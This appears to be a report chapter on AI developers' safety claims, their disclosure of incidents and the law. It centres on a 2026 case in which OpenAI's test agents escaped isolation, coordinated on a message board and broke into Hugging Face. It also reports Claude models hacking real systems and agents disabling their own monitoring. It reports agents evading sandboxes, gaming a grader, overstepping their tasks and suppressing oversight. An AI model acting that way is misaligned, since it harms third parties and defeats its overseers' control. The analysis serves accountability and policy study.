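One answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and a company might close the attacker's account well before the thousandth attempt. But real attackers learn from their failures, which the calculation doesn't account for. So even if a filter blocked every attack its developer tried, it can still be premature to claim that the filter prevents misuse.

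### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents that could plan and act over many steps without human direction, and the tests were supposed to keep them off the internet. They reached it anyway, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

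In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied how the agents had coordinated through an improvised message board. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. Some others declined to take part, and a few objected on ethical grounds.

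It is often said that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but the order of events is more complicated.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an internal team notices such access around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and the staff on call decide not to stop the tests |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after heavy agent activity crashes an internal service, then repairs the service and resumes testing |
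| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | An OpenAI alert leads to an investigation, which connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its responsibility |

OpenAI learned about the attack from Hugging Face's announcement, no later than the next day, when it got in touch, but it traced the attack to its own agents through its own alert. For more than a week after the break-in began, OpenAI did not know it was responsible. The May and July dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June alert is reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

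### What OpenAI had said before

Before the attack, OpenAI's public statements about safety dealt mostly with products. In the documents De and colleagues collected, it said it tested models "before release" and released new systems gradually, with substantial safeguards. Neither statement covered what might happen inside the company during testing. OpenAI had also invested heavily in monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. These monitors covered most of its staff's use of coding agents but were not running on the tests that led to the attack.

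OpenAI could therefore have kept every promise in those documents and still had the accident, which is the weakness of procedural claims. A reader who learned that OpenAI tested its models and monitored its agents could reasonably assume that the monitoring included agents whose safeguards had been deliberately reduced to test their hacking skills, although the company had not said so.

The Future of Life Institute's experts had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on public evidence and survey replies. Evidence collection ended eight days after an agent first reached the internet. The experts sensibly recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before doing so widely, but no outside grader could have known that the monitors were off.

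OpenAI (2026) made a clearer premature safety claim on 21 July, when it wrote that its tests "run in a highly isolated environment" while announcing that agents had escaped from that environment. The table compares this first account with the one OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Subject | 21 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | "Highly isolated", with one narrow connection for installing software | Agents had been getting around the restrictions since May |
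| Detection | The security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" | The decisive alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and staff had missed earlier signs |
| Motive | To obtain test solutions, "a rather narrow testing goal" | Most agents already had the answers and were trying to satisfy the automated grader; some had abandoned their own tasks to help the group |
| Monitoring | Monitoring of internal tests needed strengthening | The chain-of-thought monitors had not been running on these tests |

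The July post called its findings preliminary, and investigators had connected the agents to the attack only the day before. But it also said that "all evidence suggests" the models were fixated on solving the test, a confident and fairly reassuring account of motive that the later investigation complicated considerably. The statement about detection was accurate if it meant that OpenAI's own team found the link between the agents and the attack, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that OpenAI detected the attack itself.

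### Was the disclosure prompt, voluntary and complete?

OpenAI announced its responsibility quickly, about a day after discovering it. Cruise's leaders knew within hours that their car had dragged a pedestrian but took a month to report it to the federal regulator. OpenAI's worst delay came earlier, when warnings from May and June did not reach the people who could have acted on them. OpenAI said in August that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If that is true, the company failed to investigate the warnings properly but did not hide a known attack.

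The announcement was only partly voluntary. Hugging Face had already published its account and gone to the FBI, so someone might have identified OpenAI anyway. A company that expects to be identified has a good reason to speak first, whether or not it is usually candid.

OpenAI took longer to give a complete account. Its first post did not mention the 5 July incident or the earlier escapes. Fortune (2026) reported that executives from across the industry were demanding more details by 24 July, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing. On 28 July the company added that the agents had used accounts on four other services. Fortune reported the next day that one affected company, Modal Labs, had come forward itself. OpenAI then released new facts in a talk at a security conference instead of a written report, Fortune noted.

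The full report followed on 26 August, five weeks after the announcement. By then, OpenAI had let the outside investigators spend six days on its premises and had given them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their raw reasoning. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise. According to Forlini, however, OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The attack happened that week, but staff had missed the warnings in May and June, so readers have only OpenAI's account of those missed warnings, the most embarrassing part of the story. Forlini adds that OpenAI also left out the instructions it gave the agents.

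OpenAI also made new safety claims in its August account. It says that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, and that its ordinary product settings can make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. Both claims are plausible. But during the investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve a monitor's ability to spot this sort of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the July records is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar problem.

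The evidence doesn't establish that earlier safety promises affected what OpenAI disclosed. No published message shows a manager arguing for silence because of an earlier promise. OpenAI gave a partial account in July and a much harsher one in August, with the same promises behind it both times, so the promises can't explain the difference. More time to investigate and outside pressure explain it better. OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, it faced possible lawsuits, and the software supplier needed time to fix the flaws that the agents had exploited.

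### How officials reacted

Ten days after the announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing because they were worried that its models had escaped and that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve its documents and demanded that it stop this kind of testing until it could show it could do so safely. OpenAI replied that it took their questions seriously and would give them its technical report (The Next Web, *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*). Three weeks later Alabama issued a subpoena and accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney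 General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

The states' letter is weak evidence that OpenAI's earlier safety promises affected regulation. It quotes no safety promise that the company made before July, and the attorneys general would probably have been just as angry if OpenAI had never made one. They cited the statement in OpenAI's own announcement that the models ran "without production classifiers", meaning the usual filters, as evidence of recklessness, and they used the same post's wording to describe the tests OpenAI must stop.

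Companies will notice this when they decide how much to say about their next accident. An order to stop testing for dangerous abilities could discourage developers from looking for them, as Zuckerberg had said of attacks on Meta's research. But the attorneys general were objecting to tests that had harmed someone else, and they asked OpenAI to protect its whistleblowers. They also told OpenAI to preserve material covering its internal reviews and public statements about the attack, which might later show whether anyone at the company worried about contradicting an earlier claim.

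Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's collaboration in a statement that OpenAI published. The Next Web reports that he also criticised the handling of the breach and wants disclosure to be mandatory. The two positions are compatible. Hugging Face got an answer within days only because it had caught the intruders itself and a developer then chose to admit responsibility.

### Anthropic looks through its own records

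Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had found the cases by reviewing old test records, and it urged other developers to do the same. According to Axios, Meta also said in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

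Anthropic seems to have had bad news in its files that it had not read, and it learned what to look for from OpenAI's announcement. This may be a simpler explanation than unravelling, in which one company's disclosure makes the others' silence suspicious, though the episode looks a little like that too. Dye's theory separates companies that hide bad news from companies that have none, and Anthropic seems to have belonged to neither group.

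Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,000 records, missed a fourth break-in that the company disclosed on 9 September. The first search had caught at most three-quarters of the cases. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and found no more. That is reassuring, but how much depends on how far the search had improved, since a method that missed one case could miss another.

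Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it blamed a misconfiguration that connected the models to the real internet even though they had been told they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, although it found no attempt to conceal anything in the four cases. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* says that this contradicts the July explanation. "Contradicts" is a bit strong, because a misconfiguration can give models internet access that they then use recklessly, but the July explanation was more comfortable for a company that sells the models.

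OpenAI's explanation also became harsher over time. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the attack mainly as a security problem and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies. Both companies may simply have learned more, but it would be easier to rule out an instinct to protect themselves if either had ever moved from a harsher explanation to a milder one.

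Anthropic gave outside investigators broader access than OpenAI had given. It gave METR, a research organisation that had also worked on the OpenAI investigation, an initial eight weeks, records from beyond the period of the incidents, and the right to hear confidential information from employees. An outside tester had already found one case that Anthropic had not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests.

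Still, Anthropic looked for the other four cases itself and published them. That counts against a strong version of the disclosure effect, in which a company that has reassured the public can no longer admit to problems. It doesn't show how often developers are this candid, because findings that a company keeps to itself can't be counted. OpenAI's announcement may also have made staying silent riskier.

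### Overstating the danger

Developers can also overstate a technology's dangers. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, and withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Critics accused OpenAI of hype. The company released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

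GPT-2 is the standard example of an AI company raising a false alarm, but it is a weaker example than its reputation suggests. OpenAI had described its decision to withhold the full model as an experiment, and many headlines were much blunter than the announcement. A warning about a 10% risk will also look needless nine times out of ten. OpenAI's concern should be judged against the evidence it had in February 2019, and it had little either way. Withholding the model was at least easy to reverse, since OpenAI could publish it later but could not have recalled it once it was out.

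A warning can also advertise a product. In its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI said the attack involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and ended by encouraging security teams to apply for access to the models. But emphasising danger can also harm the developer. In 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model, Mythos, that could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. When the company released a successor with added safeguards in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days, citing national security. Anthropic's warnings may not have prompted the order, since the department may have relied on its own information.

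Exaggerated warnings could damage trust in the same way as exaggerated reassurance, because under Bayes' rule a confident forecast that fails should lower trust in whoever made it. Exaggerated warnings are harder to identify, though. A death caused by a product that a company called safe is clear evidence against the company's claim, but when nothing happens after a warning, the danger may never have existed, or the warning may have led people to prevent it. De and colleagues also cite critics who say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as misinformation and bias.

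## Laws and lawsuits that hold AI developers to their safety statements

A developer that calls its AI model safe must comply with laws against misleading customers and investors, although no American law requires it to make that claim. Since January 2026, a California law has also covered developers' statements about catastrophic risk. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI partly over its reassurances, and four nonprofits used five developers' own warnings against them.

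### When a safety statement is deceptive

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it probably affects what they buy or how they use it. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. State laws vary, but many work in much the same way. Deception law suits premature safety claims better than fraud law does, since an executive who sincerely believed an unsupported claim can still have broken the law.

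The usual defence is puffery, praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would take it as fact. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but became misleading once Papa John's ran it alongside specific claims about its sauce and dough. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not shown that the claims affected what customers bought.

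If an AI developer writes, "Safety is at the heart of everything we do," that is probably puffery, because no test could show it to be false. A court might take the statement more seriously if it appeared next to a specific claim.

A company that says "We run all dangerous tests in secure sandboxes under constant monitoring" is making a factual claim about its procedures. Its logs could show that a model had got out of the sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, or that the monitors were off. It might be harder to prove that the claim was material, meaning likely to affect a customer's decision. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with homework may not care how the company tests unreleased models, but a bank choosing a supplier might.

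A company needs evidence before it publishes a claim such as "Our filter blocks 99.9% of requests for help with biological weapons." By the rule of three, the filter would have to block 3,000 test requests in a row to support that figure with 95% confidence, and the test requests would have to resemble those that real attackers send.

The puffery defence gives developers a reason to avoid specific safety claims. The sentence about the filter is the most informative, but it is also the easiest to attack in court, so a cautious lawyer would delete its number first. The sentence about "the heart of everything" could stay because it is too vague to carry much legal risk, even though it is nearly useless to readers.

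### When a company has to correct itself

The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that a company's silence does not mislead investors unless the company had a duty to disclose. In 2024 it added that an omission violates the main securities anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Under this rule, an AI developer that never mentions its sandboxes is fairly safe, but it risks liability if it praises their security while omitting a known flaw.

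Companies may also have to revise old statements. Many courts recognise a duty to correct a statement that was wrong when the company made it, once the company finds out. Courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was right at the time but became inaccurate because of later events, and the federal appeals court in Chicago has rejected such a duty.

Suppose a developer called its sandbox secure in January. If it later discovers that the sandbox had a hole all along, it may have to correct the statement. But it may have no duty to disclose a breakout in May if the sandbox had held every model until that more capable one. This distinction matters in AI because each new model can defeat safeguards that worked on the last. If the developer repeated the January statement in June, however, it would be making a new statement that was false by then.

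Adding "we believe" to a safety statement gives a developer limited protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share-offering documents, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it omits important facts about its basis. Under a similar rule, the phrase "is believed to" on the OxyContin label might have counted as misleading, because Purdue had no clinical studies of OxyContin to support the belief.

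Apart from the government, only investors can enforce these duties directly, and under the main anti-fraud rule they must prove intent or recklessness. *Inflated AI claims are under fire* (Weiner, 2026) reports that investors filed 51 class actions related to AI in five years. Most alleged that a company had exaggerated what its AI could do, so courts have probably had less practice judging companies' statements about how safe their AI is.

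### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Many of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

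A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. It must then follow that framework, so the state can now enforce what used to be a voluntary pledge. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic had no such duty when it narrowed its security standard in May 2025. But the law still lets a developer weaken a promise, as long as it explains why.

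SB 53 also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This is close to a test for premature safety claims, because a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe but has no reasonable basis for saying so is not protected.

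The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is narrow. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and only if it involves certain weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would normally fall outside the ban. The ban applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause, which sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, covers only large ones.

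Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face caused no such harm and that the state said it did not meet the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

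The remaining item on the list is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds closer to the definition, but reports to the state are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

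The act forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed this group. At Cruise, the people who handled the misleading account of the crash included communications staff and a paralegal. People in similar jobs at an AI company could still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they reported a violation of the act, but might have less protection if they reported a danger that broke no rule.

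Legislators also made other late changes, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state now has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

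### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The European Union's AI Act covers more models, since it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk".

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
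| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a company with turnover of $20 billion, the maximum penalty is $600 million in Europe and $1 million in California. The European penalty for misleading information applies to what a company tells regulators when they ask, while separate EU consumer rules cover what it tells customers. California's ban applies directly to statements in a blog post or an interview.

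These laws are all too new to have much of an enforcement record. Illinois has also passed one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Connecticut has linked its protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers to its existing unfair trade practices law, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions From the Trump Administration*.

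### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The claims in the suit are allegations, not findings. On its title page, his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53.

The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public in several ways. It says the company gave assurances that:

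- it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight"
- it monitored its models robustly
- its sandboxes were secure enough to stop models breaking out and doing damage
- it used appropriate safeguards throughout development.

In fact, the state says, OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

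Most of these claims are about procedures, so puffery would be a weak defence for the more specific ones. The dispute will probably depend on OpenAI's exact words and when it published them. For example, OpenAI described its tests as "highly isolated" after the attack, so that description could not have led Hugging Face to take fewer precautions beforehand.

The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated event, and the sentence about secure sandboxes would be hard to defend. But the figure can't show how often OpenAI loses control without the number of tests. It also doesn't show how serious the losses were, which might range from a brief, harmless connection to the internet to a break-in. A developer that searched its records carefully would also find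 more cases than one that didn't look.

California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. His office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state says it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's earlier safety claims caused the alleged poor disclosure, because a company that expects the state to sue has an obvious reason to hand over as little as it can, whatever it once promised.

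OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and had worked constructively with Bonta's office. Other developers did have similar incidents, which might be relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but not to whether its own statements were accurate.

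Bonta is asking the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to, and impose civil penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations, as the total did in New Mexico's case against Meta. The nuisance claim could succeed even if every statement OpenAI made was true, because it concerns the danger to the public.

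Other states have sued over the chatbot itself. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Florida alleged in June that OpenAI had aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice. By November at least eight states had brought cases about harm to users. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

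### The lawsuit over warnings

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The blog Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including the development of superintelligence.

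Much of the opening of Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the companies' own warnings. These include Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The nonprofits agree with the warnings, writing that "Defendants are not wrong", and use them as evidence that the companies know what they are risking.

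One of the warnings the nonprofits quote comes from a document Anthropic had filed two days earlier to sell shares to the public. In it, the company said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. American law requires companies selling shares to describe their main risks, so Anthropic could not have left the subject out.

The private plaintiffs' case looks harder to win than California's. Under the Unfair Competition Law, they must show that they lost money or property, while the attorney general does not have to. They must also persuade a judge to rule that developing a technology is unlawful because its makers consider it dangerous, and to order five of the world's largest AI developers to halt that work. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit can make company lawyers more nervous about what their companies say in interviews.

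### Does the law reward accuracy or silence?

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban on misleading statements would encourage companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. A company that says nothing in interviews can't mislead anyone there. California's lawsuit adds to this worry because Bonta supported his case with the kind of candid disclosures that safety researchers had been asking for. He cited OpenAI's October report about agents disabling their monitoring, and a paper it published a month later concluding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

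California says the reassurance itself broke the law, whereas the nonprofits use warnings as evidence of what companies knew. A court can find evidence of that knowledge in internal emails even if executives never speak in public. A company can also be liable for staying silent. The Los Angeles jury in Meta's case found that the company had failed to warn users, and a nuisance claim requires no public statement. If states had to ignore whatever a company had published, they would have trouble enforcing any law, because a company could keep damaging facts from being used against it by publishing them.

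A simple calculation shows when silence pays. Suppose a developer finds a hazard, and that lawsuits will cost it D if the hazard becomes known. If it hides the hazard and someone exposes it, it must pay D plus a penalty F for concealment. With a chance s of exposure, hiding costs s(D + F) on average and disclosure costs D, so disclosure is cheaper only if

s > D/(D + F).

If D is $50 million and the penalty for concealment, F, is $1 million, disclosure is cheaper than concealment only when the chance of exposure is above 98%. The legislature's earlier $10 million maximum would have lowered that threshold to 83%, and a $50 million penalty would lower it to 50%. With no penalty for concealment, disclosure is never cheaper.

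If the penalty stays at $1 million but the law halves the cost of lawsuits for developers that report a hazard themselves, disclosure costs $25 million and the threshold is 25/51, or 49%. This lowers the threshold about as much as raising the penalty fiftyfold would.

The amounts are invented, and a long concealment could involve many violations, each with its own penalty. The calculation also leaves out conscience, customers' trust and the chance to fix the hazard before it hurts anyone. But it suggests that current American law punishes unsupported reassurance better than it encourages candour. Developers have the strongest incentive to stay silent about hazards that outsiders are unlikely to find and that no law requires them to report.

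### Rules that could make candour cheaper

If the law requires every developer to publish the same facts, a company can't avoid scrutiny by saying nothing, and its rivals can't look safer by being vaguer. SB 53 does this only partly, because it lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to promise. Since the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, developers face the least legal risk if they promise little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the right level of detail for these frameworks as one of the main questions California still has to settle.

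A more useful rule would require every developer to count losses of control by the same definition and publish the count with the number of tests it ran. Readers could then interpret California's figure of 80. The rule would also need auditors, because a developer could lower its count by searching less carefully.

Protection for good-faith reports has precedents. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because that might discourage people from fixing dangerous things. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although plaintiffs may still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could stop lawyers from using a developer's incident report as an admission while letting victims prove their case from logs and witnesses. It should not cover reports that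 the developer knew were false, such as the one Cruise submitted to federal regulators about its 2023 robotaxi crash.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. That may reassure a developer worried about bad publicity or about revealing a flaw that attackers could exploit. It is less reassuring to a developer worried about lawsuits, because the act does not bar the attorney general, who enforces it, from using a report in court.

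Confidentiality also keeps the public from checking developers' safety claims against their incident reports. If a developer tells the public that its sandboxes are secure but tells the state that a model has escaped, only officials can compare the two statements. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the law requires it to combine them and remove the names. Once a developer has fixed the flaw, the state could instead name it, so that people could compare the report with the company's public statements at the time.
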